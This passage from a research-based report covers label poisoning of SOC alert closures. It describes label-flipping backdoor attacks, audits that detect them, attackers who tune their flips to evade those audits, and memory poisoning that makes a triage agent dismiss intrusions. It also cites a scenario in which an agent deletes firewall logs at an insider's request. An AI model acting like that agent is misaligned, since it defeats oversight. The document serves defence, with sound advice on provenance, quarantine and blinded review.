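A SOC insider is in a similar position, because analysts choose dispositions but usually cannot rewrite the alerts. But FLIP also requires the attacker to have the training data or something close to it, train many models, and choose freely among thousands of labels. Mislabeling every alert about one domain is much simpler and may achieve the same goal.

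### Why the choice of features matters

To find out what makes an audit work, Dey and Islam kept the nearest-neighbor test the same and changed only the model that turned images into vectors. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong label scores higher than every correct one.

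The table shows their results for an attack that makes the model call dogs cats.

| Model that produced the vectors | AUROC of the neighbor test |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same classifier, trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned classifier had learned to treat the mislabeled dogs as cats, so its vectors for them were close to those of real cats, and the wrong labels matched those of their neighbors. The clean classifier shows that nothing else about this kind of model was at fault. It is only a control, since a defender who has the correct labels does not need an audit.

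Honest errors become harder to detect in the same way. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, who got 39% of them wrong. A neighbor test using the model's vectors flagged 45% of the labels after two passes through the data, but 9% after 40 passes. In nine tests on text, which resembles alerts more than photographs do, the neighbor test's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.59 once training had finished.

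Li, Fan and colleagues propose a different test for finding wrong labels that a model has already learned. It examines which parts of the network training would change to fit each label, and checks whether another label would match the usual pattern better. This raised the average AUROC on text to 0.72, which still means the test would rank many wrong labels as less suspicious than correct ones. They did not test it against deliberate attacks.

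A test with a high AUROC can also flag many correct labels. On the DINOv2 vectors, a test that flagged every image whose neighbors mostly disagreed with its label flagged 2,728 images and caught 68% of the 1,500 wrong labels. About 63% of the labels it flagged were correct. At a looser setting, the test caught 82% of the wrong labels and flagged about 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, in a SOC with 100,000 closures, 50 of them planted by an attacker, it would flag about 41 planted closures and 5,000 correct ones.

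### What deletion costs, and what survives it

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images, trained a new model on the rest, and checked whether the trigger still worked. Their best audit on the unmodified attack averages the DINOv2 vectors of all images with the same label, drops the 20% furthest from that average, and averages the rest to get a prototype for the label. An image is suspicious if it is closer to another label's prototype than to its own label's.

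They compared it with SPECTRE, the defense that FLIP's creators recommend, which searches the poisoned model's own vectors for unusual groups within each class. Against the truck attack, SPECTRE reduced the success rate to about 1% but deleted 20% of the training images, while the prototype audit reduced it to 0.2% and deleted 6%. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, SPECTRE would have to delete 8,555 correctly labeled images, compared with 69 for the prototype audit.

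The other three attacks used classes that look more alike, and about a quarter of each attack survived.

| Attack | Success before the audit | Success after the prototype audit | Images easy to mislabel unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks called deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Cars called trucks | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cats called dogs | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dogs called cats | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

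The last column counts the images that an attacker could mislabel without the new label differing from those of most neighboring images. No truck looks enough like a deer for this to work, but 265 dogs have mostly cats as neighbors. The count predicts only whether some of the attack might survive, not how much, and only one pair of classes in the test had a count of zero. Part of the final 24.3% is ordinary confusion, because a model trained on correct labels also classified 6% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. Alerts about remote-administration tools are probably closer to the dog and cat case than the truck and deer case, because both IT staff and intruders use these tools.

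An audit that is better at ranking wrong labels can still leave a more dangerous model. In a separate comparison on the dog attack, each audit deleted the same number of images.

| Audit | AUROC | Success of the attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor test | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The prototype audit had the lowest AUROC but gave by far the best protection. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, which consists mostly of correct labels that nobody would delete. A defender deletes only the labels at the top, where the prototype audit placed more of the wrong ones.

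Average accuracy is no better a guide. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) ran three audits on records of 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, but removing them lowered the prediction model's AUROC by 0.0003. Removing less than 1% of the data could hardly change an average, and the test labels also contained errors. A SOC could learn more by planting false closures in a copy of its own data, running the audit, and checking whether the agent still dismisses the attack those closures were meant to hide.

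### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's scoring code, so the attacker could check each flip in advance and avoid the ones that looked suspicious. On the dog attack, the prototype audit caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbor test caught 58.5% of them. The neighbor test was also much harder to evade directly. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place only five flips that passed it, compared with 579 that passed the prototype audit.

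When Dey and Islam surprised the attacker with a different audit, it caught more of the wrong labels but barely reduced the attack's success. The attacker had prepared for the prototype audit, and each audit deleted 5% of the images. The prototype audit caught 28% of the flips and the neighbor test caught 45%. The attack still worked 24% of the time after the prototype audit and 22% after the neighbor test, a difference that could be chance.

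Avoiding detection made the attack much less effective, though. Even with no audit, the evasive attacks worked less than a third of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary attack. This attacker chose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, so a stronger one could probably do better. All of these results come from one image collection, one type of classifier and one working trigger.

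### Can people spot planted labels?

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had 48 people from three data-labeling companies each inspect 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. They tested 16 kinds of poisoning, with three inspectors for each. Only one kind changed only the labels, so the result for label-only poison comes from three people, who caught 91.67% of it on average.

Across the whole study, inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At that rate, a person checking 900 clean images and 100 mislabeled ones would flag about 92 wrong labels and 82 correct ones. If only one label in 1,000 were wrong, the same person would flag about 100 correct labels for each wrong one.

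The inspectors did far worse when the attacker had altered the picture and left a plausible label. They missed more than 86% of those images, close to the rate expected from random guessing. A deceived analyst faces a similar problem, because the attacker has altered the evidence and the label seems to fit it.

Wrong alert verdicts are probably harder to spot than mislabeled photographs. An inspector can tell a truck from a deer by looking at the photograph, but the payroll alert doesn't show a reviewer whether the IT department sent the script. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) lists inadequate information as one of the main reasons people label things wrongly, and a reviewer with the same information may repeat the mistake.

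### Auditing alert closures

None of these experiments audited analysts' verdicts on alerts, so what follows is inference. The clearest lesson is that a SOC should judge its closures with vectors from a model that was not trained on those closures. A general-purpose text model could produce vectors from the raw evidence, such as the command a script ran and the process that started it. A triage model trained on the same analysts' verdicts would be a poor choice for the same reason the poisoned image classifier was.

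The SOC should also leave out the disposition, the analyst's note and any AI summary. If it included the notes, closures that mention an IT rollout would look similar because of that phrase, even if the scripts had done different things.

Whether to include the indicator is a harder choice. Suppose an attacker has planted six false closures about one domain, and *k* is 5. If the domain name dominates the vectors, each false closure's five nearest neighbors will be the other five, and all six will score 0. Without the domain name, their neighbors may be similar scripts that contacted other malicious domains, which would make the false closures stand out. Correct closures about a legitimate update server will also stand out, because the vectors no longer include the name that shows the activity is harmless. A SOC could run the audit both ways and examine closures whose scores change sharply.

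Bulk closures cause a similar problem, because alerts closed together are often each other's neighbors and have the same label. The audit should also count each batch as one closure.

A general-purpose model might also work less well on alerts than DINOv2 did on photographs. DINOv2 could already classify CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy by comparing neighbors, so it was unusually well suited to the test. A text model may place an intruder's command next to an administrator's because the words are nearly the same.

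Even good vectors would not expose most deceptions. If the intruder's disguise in the payroll example was good enough, the alert's vector would be close to those of genuine software updates, and the false closure would look like one of the most reliable labels in the set.

### The correct label that an audit may delete

An audit that follows the majority can delete correct labels when the majority is wrong. In the ten-alert example, suppose an attacker with a stolen account also changes alerts 1 and 2 to benign. Alert 3 is then the only correctly labeled alert in its group, and it scores 1, while the three false closures score 0.33 each. Deleting the most suspicious label would remove the only record that an analyst had noticed the attack, and an agent looking up past cases would then find only benign precedents.

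A label audit can flag a correct label even when there is no attacker. Eleven analysts might follow a faulty runbook and close alerts about a domain as benign, while the twelfth phones the IT department, learns that nobody recognizes the domain, and records a true positive. The audit would flag the twelfth analyst's label because it disagrees with the others.

Correct true positives are at risk even when every label is right, because attacks are rare. If 1% of the alerts in a group of similar ones are malicious, about 99% of a malicious alert's neighbors will be benign, so a correct "true positive" will score close to 1, while a wrong benign closure in the same group will score close to 0. Some audits make this worse by treating isolation itself as suspicious. One of the eight tests in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) flags items that have unusually few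 close neighbors, as a new kind of attack often would.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proves a related result about training methods that correct for noisy labels. These methods usually help with items that appear many times in the data, but with rare items they have a substantial chance of doing worse than leaving the labels alone. This is because a small group of labels can easily have a wrong majority. If analysts independently mislabel 20% of alerts, about 10% of groups of three labels will have a wrong majority, compared with only 0.1% of groups of 21.

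A SOC can reduce the danger by ranking benign closures and true positives separately, and by never letting an audit delete or change a true positive automatically. True positives should be rare enough for a person to re-review each one the audit flags. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that relabeling can add new errors, so changing any label automatically is risky.

Setting a doubtful closure aside is safer than deleting it. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a study of evidence recovered from computer memory, marks an item as unsuitable for training when detection rules contradict its "benign" label. It doesn't treat the label as wrong, because the rules also fire on legitimate activity, such as that of security software. A SOC could likewise keep a flagged closure in its records but exclude it from the agent's precedents.

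The score also can't show intent, because it depends only on the alerts' vectors and labels. Alert 4 would score 1 whether an insider, a thief with a stolen password or a tired analyst had closed it.

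## How should a team investigate a suspicious set of closures?

A SOC can limit the damage from false feedback before it knows who caused it. An investigation should start with steps that make sense whatever the cause, and consider motives only once there is evidence about them.

Suppose a SOC discovers an intruder who has been using a remote-support program that the company's IT department also uses. In the previous month, analysts closed 20 alerts about the program as benign, and the triage agent has since dismissed several more. The 20 closures may be correct, mistaken or planted.

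### Save the records

Almost every later step can destroy evidence. Reopening an alert may overwrite its status, deleting a lesson changes the agent's memory, and a message to the analyst may warn a thief who is reading her mail. Before doing any of this, the team should copy:

- the case history, with earlier versions of each entry
- sign-in, session and device records
- the agent's memory, instructions and model version, and the log of which past cases it read before each verdict
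- the raw evidence behind the alerts, because logs expire and web pages disappear

The copies belong where neither the agent nor the analysts' accounts can change them. If the team also records a hash of each file, it can show later that nobody altered the copies.

The Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies recommend logging what information an agent retrieves and how it uses its memory, denying agents write access to logs, and requiring human approval for any log deletion. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

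Each memory entry also needs a record of its provenance, or where it came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that records which agent created each entry and through which interface, along with every later change, its time and its author. Investigators can then isolate everything one agent wrote. A SOC would also need to record the analyst's account, the session and the case number, most of which Microsoft's audit record already includes.

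### Stop the agent from using the suspect entries

The team should next quarantine all 20 closures, keeping them on file but preventing the agent from using them. In a pipeline like Elastic's, engineers can exclude the cases from the lookup. In Microsoft's agent, an administrator can reject a saved lesson. If a developer has already trained a model on the closures, the SOC can return to an earlier version of the model or send every alert about the program to a person.

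The team can stop the agent from using the suspicious closures as precedents before proving that anything is wrong. If the closures turn out to be correct, the SOC loses some useful precedents for a few days and its analysts handle some extra alerts. If they are false and the agent keeps using them, it may dismiss an alert about the intruder's next move.

Quarantining the original entries may not be enough, because the agent may have spread the poison to new ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned agent memory, distinguishes persistence, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original poison, from propagation, in which it writes the poison into new entries. Comparing copies of the memory from before and after the original entry shows which entries carried the poison first. In the example, the team should also quarantine any benign closures that the agent proposed after reading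 one of the 20, including those an analyst approved with one click.

A SOC could instead restore the whole memory from a date before the first suspect closure. This would discard every honest correction since that date, and the team may not know when the poisoning began. The six agencies recommend versioning and rollback to "known-good agent behaviours", but their guidance doesn't explain how to roll back memory. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for the ability to restore the last known safe state.

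*memorywire* (2026) tested ways of recovering a memory that contained 30 planted entries. Its score rewards removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison from returning:

recovery = 2*ER* / (*E* + *R*) × *P*

*E* is the share of poison removed, *R* is the share of useful memory retained, and *P* measures resistance to the poison's return. Wiping the memory and doing nothing both score zero, because the first makes *R* zero and the second leaves *E* at zero. Provenance and rollback worked, but searching the entries for unusual content did not. The benchmark came from the same project as the tool, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

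When an entry mixed a planted instruction with a true fact, every automatic method that kept the fact failed. An analyst's note could cause the same problem if it correctly identified an updater and then added that scripts on payroll laptops are normal. *memorywire*'s solution is to quarantine such entries for a person to review.

### Reopen the alerts and hunt for missed intrusions

The intruder may still control some of the 20 machines, so incident responders should reopen the alerts immediately. If they confirm that one was malicious, they should search the rest of the network for its indicators and recheck similar alerts that the agent dismissed.

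When a search finds no records, responders should rule out a faulty search or a missing log before accepting that the alert was harmless. The investigator may have used the wrong machine name or time range, or the log may have expired. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, investigations in which an AI agent's searches found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 dismissals of real attacks.

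The responders will know which closures are under suspicion, so other people should judge how well the analysts handled them.

### Re-review the closures without revealing which are suspect

The team draws 20 control closures at random from alerts that the same rules triggered in the same weeks, on machines and programs that the intruder did not use. These controls should be about as hard to judge as the suspect closures. Two analysts who handled none of the 40 alerts then review them separately, in random order. They see copies of the evidence without the original verdict, author, note or AI summary, and nobody tells them which alerts prompted the review. The team also adds ten alerts that analysts originally escalated, so that the reviewers don't assume every case was closed as benign.

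Without controls, a team that found ten badly handled closures would not know whether ten was unusual. Hiding the suspicion from reviewers matters because people who expect wrongdoing tend to find more of it, as in the invented hospital example from Green and colleagues. The blinding may fail in a small SOC if everyone knows about the intrusion. To check the blinding, the team can ask each reviewer afterward to guess which alerts were suspect. If no suitable reviewers are left, it can borrow some from outside.

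Real attacks are rare, so most control closures will be correct even if analysts were careless. The reviewers should therefore judge separately whether the evidence available on the day justified closing each alert. They should not see anything learned later, such as a threat report naming the domain. Someone else then checks all 40 alerts against sources outside the original evidence, such as installation records on the software-deployment server and phone calls to IT. If a closure looked justified at the time but fails this check, that suggests the analyst had false or missing information.

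If the reviewers disagree about an alert, a third person can examine it, but the team should still count the disagreements. Alerts that careful reviewers disagree about are weak evidence against the analyst who closed them.

The triage agent is a poor choice to review the closures because its memory may contain the false ones. AI agents can also make their verdicts worse by reconsidering them. Tsegai and colleagues tried two ways of having an agent review its own work. The first changed 16 verdicts from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, and the second changed 25 from wrong to right and 132 from right to wrong.

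### Check the sessions and ask the analyst

For each of the 40 closures, the team should find out which device and address the session came from, how the user signed in, and whether the analyst was on duty. The checks should cover the controls, because an unfamiliar laptop means little if analysts also used one for half of them.

The analyst may know something that isn't in any log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month field study in a university's SOC, found that triage required both formal procedures and local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts. An analyst might remember that IT had announced a program's installation in a meeting, or that a shift lead told everyone to close alerts about it.

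The team should talk to the analyst soon after saving the records, before she forgets the details. If someone may have stolen her account, the team should call her or meet in person. The interviewer can ask about several control closures along with the suspect ones, starting with "What did you look at?" instead of "Why did you ignore this?" She should be able to see the original alert, because few people remember one closure among hundreds.

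A poor written explanation is weak evidence of bad faith. In the European field study, 63% of correct verdicts came with one. Even if every poisoned closure had a poor explanation, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1.6 to 1,000. The true ratio could be below 1, since an attacker who wants to teach the agent has a motive to write a clear and convincing explanation. Several vague explanations from the same analyst also shouldn't count as separate evidence, because some people always write that way.

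### Replay past alerts with and without the entries

To check whether the suspect closures changed the agent's verdicts, the team can replay alerts with known answers, some malicious and some harmless, through a copy of the agent. It runs the test with all the entries in memory, then without the 20 suspect entries, and then, for comparison, without only the 20 controls. Every run should use the same model version and saved evidence, and the copy must not be able to close real cases or write to the live memory. Each version of the test needs several runs because language models can answer the same question differently.

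Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, used replay to find poisoned memories in two simple agents. One answered multiple-choice questions, and the poison made it choose wrong answers when a question mentioned food. The other shopped online, and the poison steered requests for toothbrushes to a particular product. For each harmful result, the researchers removed one memory at a time and ran the task again:

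influence of a memory = harm with it − harm without it

Harm was scored as 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attacks originally succeeded 50–83% of the time. Deleting the most influential memories reduced this to 28–48%. When the researchers also looked for memories that contradicted similar ones, the success rate fell to 0–10%. They ranked all the memories before deleting any, so that early deletions would not affect later scores.

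When about a quarter of the memory was poisoned, the combined method failed and the attacks still worked 40–87% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest that a rollback may work better at that point. Removing one false memory made little difference because others supported the same answer, so a SOC should remove all 20 suspect closures together before testing them one by one.

Their results may be optimistic because the researchers measured success on the same tasks they had used to find the poison. The models they tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, are all now old. The method also depends on somebody noticing a harmful result.

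Replay cannot show intent. Even a planted closure may have no effect if the agent never retrieved it.

### Four ways the example could turn out

The table shows four invented sets of results for the 20 suspect and 20 control closures. "Unjustified" means that neither reviewer would have closed the alert on the original evidence. None of the control alerts proves malicious in any set.

| Finding | Faulty runbook | Stolen account | Deceived analyst | Unsettled |
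|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect closures unjustified | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Control closures unjustified | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Suspect alerts that proved malicious | 9 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Who closed those alerts | Six analysts | One account | Three analysts | Two analysts |
| Sessions | Normal | New device, on two nights off duty | Normal | Normal |
| Analysts' account of events | All followed the same instruction | She does not recognize the closures | All relied on an email from IT | They do not remember |
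| Known attacks dismissed in replay, with and without the suspect closures | 9 of 10, then 8 | 9 of 10, then 2 | 9 of 10, then 2 | 4 of 10, then 3 |

In the runbook version, analysts handled the control alerts almost as badly as the suspect ones. The problem therefore extends beyond the intruder's program, and six people made the same mistake because they followed the same instruction. Removing the suspect closures barely improves the replay because the agent learns the same bad habit from the controls. The team should still check who last changed the runbook, since an intruder could have edited it.

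In the stolen-account version, the device and the analyst's absence are better evidence than the gap between 12 and 2. If all 40 closures were independent decisions, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance only about once in 900 times. But the 12 closures came from two sessions, so they may reflect only one or two decisions. An insider could also sign in from a new laptop on a night off and later deny it, so the team needs independent evidence of where the analyst was and how the device gained access.

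The deceived analysts' closures looked reasonable to the reviewers, and only the outside checks revealed that 12 alerts were malicious. The same thing could happen if someone in IT gave a wrong answer in good faith, so the team would need evidence that an intruder had sent the email, such as a sign-in to the IT employee's mailbox from the intruder's address.

In the last version, the cause remains unclear. Even if the decisions were independent, a gap of at least 4 to 2 in that direction would appear by chance about a third of the time. Two ordinary mistakes could explain why the malicious alerts were closed, but so could an insider who closed one or both on purpose. The team should correct the two dispositions and record the cause as unknown.

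### Measure ordinary error in advance

The investigation is easier if the SOC already knows how often its analysts make mistakes. It can find out by seeding the queue with alerts whose correct answers it knows. Companies that pay online workers to label data do the same with "gold questions". *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule comes from work on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. For an analyst who closes 400 alerts a month, it would mean 20 seeded alerts.

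Airports have a closer equivalent. Their X-ray machines sometimes project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the scan of a real passenger's bag and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The system aimed to project a threat onto the scans of 2.9% of bags.

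The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences in skill instead of chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

On average, an officer needed 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. If the same figures applied to alerts as to bags, 20 seeded threats would give a reliability of only 0.27, and an analyst who received 20 a month would need almost 11 months to reach 0.8.

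A month of results is therefore more useful for judging the team than an individual. Twelve analysts would see 240 seeded threats between them. If they missed 24, the team's miss rate would probably be between 7% and 14%, assuming independent mistakes. The SOC should also seed harmless alerts that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

The same airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and other prohibited items. Officers who scored higher on the projected images were more likely to find these real objects. But officers detected a smaller share of the real objects than of the images, so the miss rate on seeded cases may be too low. Seeding can also make people more alert by making threats less rare.

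People learn to recognize the tests. Officers at another airport thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. At the airport in the study, average scores rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. Online workers also flag gold questions when the same few are reused, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that they can collude to defeat the checks.

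An insider may recognize the seeded test alerts, so a good score on them does not clear anyone. To make them harder to recognize, the SOC should base them on realistic staged activity, replace them often, and keep the answer key outside the case system. It also has to exclude the seeded cases from the agent's memory and training data, or an analyst's mistake on a test would become a false precedent.

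### Decisions that depend on intent

Quarantining entries, correcting dispositions and hunting for missed intrusions are the right steps whether a faulty runbook or a spy caused the suspicious closures. Whether to permanently disable an analyst's account, discipline the analyst or publicly name an attacker depends on who acted and why.

If someone is using an analyst's account to close reports and reconnect machines during an attack, as in the Huntress case, the SOC should suspend the account at once. A temporary suspension also protects the analyst if a thief is using her account, and the SOC should explain it to her that way. Once the SOC has secured the account, it can restore her access through a new sign-in.

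Even strong evidence of poisoning may be weak evidence against the analyst. In the earlier example with 2,000 domains, the probability of poisoning was 63%. If insiders caused a third of such cases, and people who stole credentials or deceived analysts caused the rest, the probability that the analyst acted in bad faith would be 21%. A false accusation could end her career, and it would leave in place the runbook or intruder that caused the false closures. Colleagues who saw this might escalate every doubtful alert, or stop admitting mistakes that the SOC needs to correct.

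People outside the SOC should help decide, because the SOC's managers may have written the runbook, be friends or rivals of the analyst, or want to explain a missed intrusion. Human resources staff and lawyers can say what the company may search, how to interview an employee fairly and what evidence a disciplinary decision requires.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on insider threat teams in January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, it is written for critical infrastructure but relevant to other organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* describes four stages (plan, organize, execute and maintain), with organizations choosing the team and its procedures before an incident. CISA also stresses confidentiality and legal compliance in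 the guidance. In its announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, CISA warned about simple human error as well as malice.

CISA's *Insider Threat* page bases threat assessments on behavior, and the investigation's report should do the same. It should state findings that others can check, such as "Twelve closures came from a device not previously linked to this account." It should not accuse the analyst of planting those closures, because the same records might also fit someone who stole access to the account.
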